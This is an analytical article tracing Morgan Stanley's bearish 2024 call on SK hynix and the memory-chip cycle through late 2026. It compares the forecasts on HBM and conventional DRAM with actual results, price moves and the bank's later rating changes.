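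This was awkward for the bank's stock advice but mixed evidence for its forecast. The bank had cited Chinese competition and excess inventory among its reasons for expecting conventional DRAM to weaken. But the HBM3E delay held back supply that it had expected to create the surplus. Macquarie had taken a much harsher view of Samsung, calling it a "sick semiconductor giant". According to Cho, in *Will Morgan Stanley prove its credibility?*, Macquarie cut its target price from 125,000 won to 64,000, while Morgan Stanley's was still 76,000.

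Samsung's chip division made a profit of 3.86 trillion won in the final figures, below the 4 trillion that analysts expected, The Korea Times (2024) reported. One-off costs and losses outside memory explain much of the weakness. Samsung's memory sales rose 112% from a year earlier to 22.07 trillion won, and The Asia Business Daily's *Q3 Semiconductor Operating Profit Falls Below 4 Trillion* gives an estimate of nearly 7 trillion won for memory profit before one-off costs, which would be a margin of about 32%.

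### SK hynix's reply

On 24 October, SK hynix reported a record quarterly operating profit of 7.03 trillion won, compared with a forecast of 6.8 trillion and a loss of 1.8 trillion a year earlier. The previous record, set during the 2018 boom, was 6.47 trillion, according to the company's release as republished by Startup Recipe. Revenue rose 94% to 17.57 trillion won. HBM sales rose more than 70% from the previous quarter and more than 330% from a year earlier.

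On the conference call, an analyst from Daiwa Securities asked about an HBM oversupply in 2025, citing growing supply and possible delays to Nvidia's new Blackwell accelerators. Reuters' *Nvidia supplier SK Hynix plays down AI chip oversupply concerns* reported that Kim Kyu-hyun, the head of DRAM marketing, replied that it was "premature" to talk about a slowdown in demand for AI chips and HBM. According to the transcript in Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Achieves Record Revenue with Strong AI Memory Demand*, SK hynix had already settled volumes and prices for 2025 with most of its HBM customers. Each new generation was harder to make, lost more of its output to defects and still needed customers' approval. The company therefore expected the industry to struggle to supply enough HBM of the required quality, and demand to stay ahead of supply in 2025.

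As a seller, SK hynix was not a neutral judge of the HBM market, but some of what it said was based on more than optimism. It knew what its customers had signed, which outside analysts did not. It also said that it lacked the capacity to meet all the extra orders it was receiving, and would convert lines from older products to HBM3E. But it could not know how much of this memory customers would use, or how much they would order for 2026.

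The company also expected HBM to keep limiting the supply of conventional DRAM. It estimated that HBM3E needed two to three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that HBM4 would need more than three times as much. If HBM demand held up, Morgan Stanley's forecast of a long decline in conventional DRAM would therefore also be in doubt.

For the moment, though, the conventional memory business was as weak as the bank had said. SK hynix had expected its DRAM shipments to grow slightly in the quarter, but they shrank slightly, mainly because of the PC market. Its NAND shipments fell by around 15%, compared with the 5% or so it had planned for. The company was cutting DDR4 production sooner than planned because of weak demand and Chinese competition, and it expected stocks of older products to return to normal only in the first half of 2025.

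By a rough calculation, HBM accounted for practically all the growth in the company's DRAM revenue in the third quarter. DRAM prices rose by around 15% and shipments fell by perhaps 2%, so DRAM revenue grew by about 13%. If third-quarter DRAM revenue is set at 100, the previous quarter's was about 89. HBM revenue rose from at most 18 to 30, while revenue from other DRAM stayed at about 70.

### The bank's admission

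Morgan Stanley responded the same day. "Our assessment of Hynix stock was wrong in the near term", Kim, Liu and their colleagues wrote, "but not the memory cycle peak". They raised their target from 120,000 won to 130,000 won and kept the underweight rating, according to Bloomberg's *Morgan Stanley Analysts Say They Were Wrong on SK Hynix Target* (2024). The new target was still the lowest of any firm covering the company, and SK hynix remained their least preferred memory stock. They wrote that "clouds are forming" from the fourth quarter, as shortages ended, growth slowed and prices fell.

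The admission covered only the near-term share price and left the forecast of a downturn in 2025 in place. SK hynix's record quarter could not disprove that forecast, but it was hard to square with the bank's view in September, reported by KED Global, that the company was unlikely to meet its guidance in the coming quarters. The shares had also moved against the bank's expectations, rising 32% from their close on 19 September by 25 October. A client who had sold SK hynix on 19 September and bought Samsung would have done badly. On the morning of its results, SK hynix was up 38.5% for the year, while Samsung was down 24.7%.

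The bank had some reason to stand by its view of the cycle, because it had defined the peak by the rate of growth. SK hynix's year-on-year revenue growth slowed from 125% in the second quarter to 94% in the third, even though sales set a record.

The raised target was also more pessimistic relative to the share price than the September one. In September the bank's target was 26% below the market price. The raised target was 35% below the 25 October close of 201,000 won. To keep the gap at 26%, the bank would have had to raise its target to about 148,000 won.

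## How the forecast compares with what happened, November 2024 to December 2026

Morgan Stanley was roughly right about the first few months. Prices of older DRAM and of NAND fell in late 2024 and early 2025, largely for the reasons the bank had given. But there was no HBM surplus in 2025 or 2026, and by October 2025 conventional DRAM, which the bank had expected to decline through 2026, was also in short supply.

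| Forecast of September 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Growth peaks in the fourth quarter of 2024 | SK hynix's growth slowed until 2025, then reached 328% in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Conventional DRAM declines through 2026 | Prices fell for a few months, then rose steeply |
| HBM supply more than doubles in 2025 and passes demand | Supply grew fast, but SK hynix sold all of it |
| Growth in AI investment drops to 8% in 2025 | Very unlikely, given how much HBM customers bought |
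| SK hynix's margin peaks in early 2025, and its NAND business is weak | NAND was weak at first; the margin rose from 42% in early 2025 to 80% in late 2026 |

Growth slowed, as the report forecast. SK hynix's year-on-year revenue growth fell from 94% in the third quarter of 2024 to 75% in the fourth, and was about 39% in the third quarter of 2025, a figure calculated from its 2026 results. But the forecast was of little use to investors, because anyone who took the slowdown for the top of the cycle missed a year in which revenue more than quadrupled.

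### The weak months

SK hynix earned a record 8.1 trillion won in the fourth quarter of 2024, although prices of older chips were falling. 신 (2025), in *어려운 업황에서 돋보이는 경쟁력* (roughly, "competitiveness that stands out in a difficult market"), attributed the decline to weak demand for devices and growing Chinese supply, both of which Morgan Stanley had named in September. The company's average DRAM price still rose 10% because HBM and other expensive products made up more of its sales.

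NAND did worse, with its average price falling by about 5% that quarter, according to a broker's note of 24 January 2025, *좀더 여유를 가지고 저점 매수하는 전략 권고* (roughly, "take more time and buy at the low"). For the first quarter of 2025, the note forecast that DDR4 and NAND prices would fall another 10% to 15%, DDR5 prices would fall 5% to 10%, and SK hynix's operating profit would drop by a quarter, to 6 trillion won.

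The profit was 7.4 trillion won. *적극적인 매매 결정이 어려운 시기* (2025; roughly, "a hard time for bold trading decisions") reported that SK hynix's DRAM shipments fell 9% but the average DRAM price held steady, helped by the newest HBM3E stacks. The average NAND price fell 20%, partly because the company sold more single chips, but the note still put the NAND business slightly in profit. NAND had been Morgan Stanley's "primary concern" in September, and that concern was reasonable for these two quarters.

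Some of the bank's critics also became more cautious. Shinyoung Securities had forecast an HBM shortage for 2025, but in November 2024 it cut its earnings forecast for SK hynix because of customers' inventories and new Chinese supply, as Asia Business Daily's *[Click eStock] "SK Hynix, Earnings Outlook Downgraded... Target Price Down 8.3%* reported. Shinyoung expected prices to recover from the second half of 2025, which was much closer to what happened than a decline through 2026.

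The market began to turn in March 2025. Micron told customers that it would raise some DRAM prices, and SK hynix's head of sales, Lee Sang-rak, told shareholders that customers had used up most of their excess stock in the second half of 2024. Lee was not sure the improvement would last. Some customers were ordering early to get ahead of American tariffs, according to Fidelity's *SK Hynix says some customers brought forward orders ahead of US tariffs*, so some of these orders might only have replaced later ones.

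### Why the HBM surplus did not come

The bank seems to have been right that HBM supply would grow very quickly. SK hynix forecast in January 2025 that its HBM sales would more than double that year. In March, *1Q25 Preview* (차, 2025) raised an estimate of the company's HBM capacity at the end of 2025 from 150,000 to 170,000 wafers a month, because SK hynix was converting an older plant at Cheongju. The bank's critics had expected slower expansion. Hwang of Samsung Securities, for example, had used the 150,000 figure to argue against a glut.

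SK hynix sold this output anyway. On 27 March 2025 Kwak, the chief executive, told shareholders that the company had sold all its HBM for the year and would settle 2026 volumes by mid-year, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "HBM Volume for Next Year to be Completed*. The 2026 negotiations took longer than planned, which the company blamed in October on outside uncertainties and changing technical requirements. For a few months, a pessimist could have pointed out that buyers were slow to commit.

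The delay did not lead to weaker orders. On 29 October 2025 SK hynix said it had sold out of HBM every year since 2023 and expected supply to stay tight through 2027, as Kim reported in The Asia Business Daily. Large-scale stockpiling by customers in 2025 should have weakened their orders in 2026, but SK hynix's results for that year show no such drop.

The mistake was therefore mainly about demand, and probably began with the forecast for AI investment. If the technology companies had increased their investment by only 8% in 2025, they could hardly have absorbed a doubling of HBM supply. Customers took the extra HBM and then asked for more, so investment very likely grew far faster than 8%. This evidence is indirect, since it comes from memory sales and not from the spending of the ten companies in the bank's forecast. Spending was still accelerating in October 2026, when SK hynix cited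 a market research forecast that the large cloud companies would raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027.

Samsung's trouble in getting its HBM3E approved by Nvidia probably helped to keep the market tight, and the bank later cited reduced competition in HBM when it upgraded SK hynix. But the delay cannot be the whole explanation, because the shortage continued after Samsung's arrival, which was supposed to cause the surplus. By August 2026 Samsung had entered the market for HBM4, and LS Securities thought this might reduce the premium that SK hynix could charge, according to Edaily's *Stock Reports*. Two months later, SK hynix said that customers wanted more than twice as much as it could supply.

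### How HBM tightened the rest of the market

The forecast for conventional DRAM failed largely because the HBM forecast was wrong. BNP Paribas had feared that manufacturers would switch unsold HBM wafers to conventional DRAM, but the HBM sold, so this did not happen.

HBM was about 20% of SK hynix's DRAM shipments in October 2025, but Cha had estimated that it would take up 31% of the company's DRAM capacity by the end of that year. The other 69% of capacity would then produce 80% of the bits. On these figures, a bit of HBM needs roughly 1.8 times as much capacity as a bit of conventional DRAM, and SK hynix could have made around 45% more conventional DRAM if it had made no HBM.

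AI also increased demand for ordinary memory, which few people had stressed in the 2024 debate. Companies that run trained models for many users need ordinary servers as well as accelerators, and those servers use DDR5 and NAND drives. In October 2025 SK hynix expected total server shipments to grow by almost 20% in 2026. Its DDR5 stock had fallen to about two weeks of sales, according to Wallstreetcn's *What does SK Hynix's "sold out" mean?* (2025). Morgan Stanley now expected DRAM contract prices to rise by nearly 20% in the last quarter of 2025, and NAND prices by 10% to 15%.

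Prices rose much further in 2026. In August, Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that DRAM prices had at one point been 700% higher than a year earlier, or eight times as high. 张 summarizes the analysts' report in *大摩Shawn Kim“空转多* (roughly, "Morgan Stanley's Shawn Kim turns from bear to bull").

### The market in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won, up 328% from a year earlier. Its operating profit was 83.3 trillion won, a margin of 80% and more than three and a half times its operating profit for all of 2024. Net profit was much lower, at 39.8 trillion won, mainly because of currency losses and a fall in the value of its investments.

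SK hynix said on the results call that higher HBM4 prices in 2027 would narrow the gap in profitability between HBM and conventional DRAM, as reported in 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (roughly, "demand is twice supply: the SK hynix call"). This implies that conventional DRAM had become the more profitable of the two. HBM buyers settle prices a year ahead, so HBM prices lag in a fast-rising market. Morgan Stanley had expected both products to lose value, and had not expected conventional DRAM to become more profitable than HBM.

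SK hynix had also begun to sell memory under long-term agreements, which commit customers to buy set volumes. It had signed them with 14 customers, including large cloud companies, for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements typically run for five years, and prices follow the market within an agreed range, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026). Customers also pay deposits, which make cancelling more expensive.

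The company said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, but this included volumes it was still negotiating. The forecast that the shortage will last through 2030 comes from the company itself, which has an interest in customers believing it. The claim that demand is double its supply may also overstate demand, because buyers may be ordering more than they need, as they did before the slump of 2022.

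Morningstar's *Raising Fair Value Estimates for Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix* was more reserved about the agreements. It estimated that most would last three years and that customers guaranteed about 20% of the contract value, and it expected a lot of new supply within two years. As in earlier cycles, high profits were paying for new capacity. SK hynix planned to invest at least 40 trillion won in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, and significantly more in 2027.

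### Morgan Stanley changes its mind, and warns again

Morgan Stanley reversed its advice on SK hynix between its partial admission in October 2024 and 29 October 2025, raising the stock first to equal-weight and then to overweight.

| Date | Rating | Target price (won) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2024 | Underweight | 120,000 |
| 24 October 2024 | Underweight | 130,000 |
| Upgrade, by October 2025 | Overweight | 410,000 |
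| 29 October 2025 | Overweight | 630,000 |
| January 2026 | Overweight | 840,000 |
| August 2026 | Overweight | 2,600,000 |
| 9 November 2026 | Overweight | 1,600,000 |

AllMind AI's *Morgan Stanley upgrades SK Hynix stock rating to Overweight on HBM outlook* attributes the second upgrade to less risk from HBM competition, more sustainable margins, and much higher prices for NAND and conventional DRAM. The bank had downgraded the company over the same issues. Kim and Liu, who wrote "Winter Looms", also wrote the October 2025 report that set the target at 630,000 won. They put this 15% above the market price, so the shares were already trading at about 548,000 won, more than three and a half times their close on 19 September 2024. The January 2026 target comes from an item on the investor site Webull.

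The bank turned cautious again on 6 July 2026, when its strategists advised clients to move out of memory shares and into large cloud companies such as Alphabet and Amazon. They did so because analysts were no longer raising their earnings forecasts for chipmakers as quickly. Samsung and SK hynix shares each fell more than 6%, according to 문 (2026), in *삼성·SK 비중 줄이고 '이 주식' 사라"...'반도체 저승사자' 모건스탠리의 경고* (roughly, "cut Samsung and SK, and buy this stock").

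Kim then forecast, in a report on 21 July, that contract prices would peak in the fourth quarter. Firms that build NAND chips into finished products held about 13 weeks of stock, close to the pandemic peak of 15 weeks, and spot prices were weakening. But Joseph Moore, who covers American chipmakers for Morgan Stanley, thought DRAM shortages might last until 2028. 张 explains in *被SK海力士踢出局！“韩国芯片唱空专业户”大摩在韩快混不下去了* (roughly, "kicked out by SK hynix") that Moore looks mainly at spending by American cloud companies, while Kim watches Asian distributors, where the first signs of trouble tend to appear.

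Neither side of this argument was as pessimistic as "Winter Looms". In August, after share prices had fallen sharply, Kim called the decline a small dip, saw a chance to buy and kept the price target for SK hynix at 2.6 million won. In October the bank warned that memory shares often look cheapest just before profits peak, because investors assume that the high profits will last. Memory shares had peaked about four months before profits did in 2008 and 2012, and eight months before in 2018. The bank expected new capacity to come into use from the second half of 2027, according to 李 in *大摩：存储股在周期顶部往往看似最便宜，但也最危险* (roughly, "memory shares often look cheapest, and are most dangerous, at the top of the cycle").

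On 9 November Kim's team cut the target by 38%, to 1.6 million won, for reasons reported in 证券时报's *全面下调，股市“吹哨人”突发警告，矛头直指三星、海力士* (2026), an article from China's Securities Times. The analysts said investors were worried about an earnings cliff in 2028, when supply would catch up with demand. The bank had assumed a DRAM margin of almost 60% until 2035. It now assumed an average of about 40% for 2029 to 2035, close to the historical norm, and 32% for SK hynix's DRAM. At the same sales, a fall from 60% to 40% reduces profit by a third.

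The bank also expected HBM's margin to be 20 percentage points above conventional DRAM's in 2029, and the gap to close by 2033. Its American team had moved about 5 gigawatts of data center projects from 2028 to 2029, which reduced expected 2028 growth in new data center capacity to 9%.

These changes mattered even though the bank raised its earnings-per-share forecasts for 2026 to 2028, partly because it expected buybacks to reduce the number of shares. In October 2025 it had valued SK hynix with a residual income model, which adds a company's book value to the future profits it earns beyond the return shareholders require. In such a model, weaker profits in the 2030s lower the value today.

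The bank kept its overweight rating because the shares had fallen even further than its estimate of their value, leaving the new target 41% above the market price of 1,132,000 won. As in 2024, the bank preferred Samsung, which it named its top pick. Korean brokers' targets for SK hynix went as high as 4 million won, according to 이데일리's *400만닉스 vs 160만닉스"…증권가 전망 '극과 극' 이유는* (2026), but some brokers also began to cut theirs. 이 (2026) reported in *삼전닉스 목표가 줄하향···반도체 호황에도 눈높이 낮춘 증권사들* that by 20 November they were citing data center delays and stronger HBM competition.

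### The share price and the reputation of the 2024 call

SK hynix closed at 1,337,000 won on 3 December 2026, according to *SK Hynix-Aktie +3,6%* (2026). That is about 11 times Morgan Stanley's 2024 price target and almost nine times the close of 152,800 won on 19 September 2024. The prices appear comparable, since there is no sign that the company split its Korean shares between those dates.

The shares did not approach 120,000 won in the months after the report. As of April 2025, their 52-week low was 152,800 won (김, 2025, *1Q25 Review*), the closing price on the first day of trading after the downgrade. According to its *Research Disclosures & Disclaimers*, UBS kept a buy rating throughout and had a target of 231,000 won at the end of September 2024.

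*The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that by 28 October 2026 the shares had lost just over half their value since their mid-year peak. Investors feared that delays in building data centers and doubts about returns would slow AI spending. The company was reporting record profits at the time, so the bank's old argument that memory shares can fall while earnings rise was correct in 2026. The 2024 call was still wrong, because even after the fall the shares were worth many times what they had been when the bank said to sell.

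Press accounts differ on the call. The Securities Times includes it in a list of warnings that earned Kim the nickname "grim reaper" of Korean chips, and credits Kim with several precise forecasts at turning points. But it mentions only that the 2024 report helped to set off a sharp fall in share prices, from which SK hynix soon recovered. 문 recalls that the bank later admitted an error and restored its target. 张 describes the warnings of 2017 and 2021 as prescient and the 2024 HBM forecast as off the mark.

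The reports may also have lost the bank business, though this is press speculation. SK hynix chose Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, but not Morgan Stanley, to lead its American share listing of about $26.5 billion in July 2026. 张 cites unnamed bankers who said that people in Morgan Stanley's Seoul office wondered whether Kim's negative reports were to blame. But the bank had rated SK hynix overweight since 2025.
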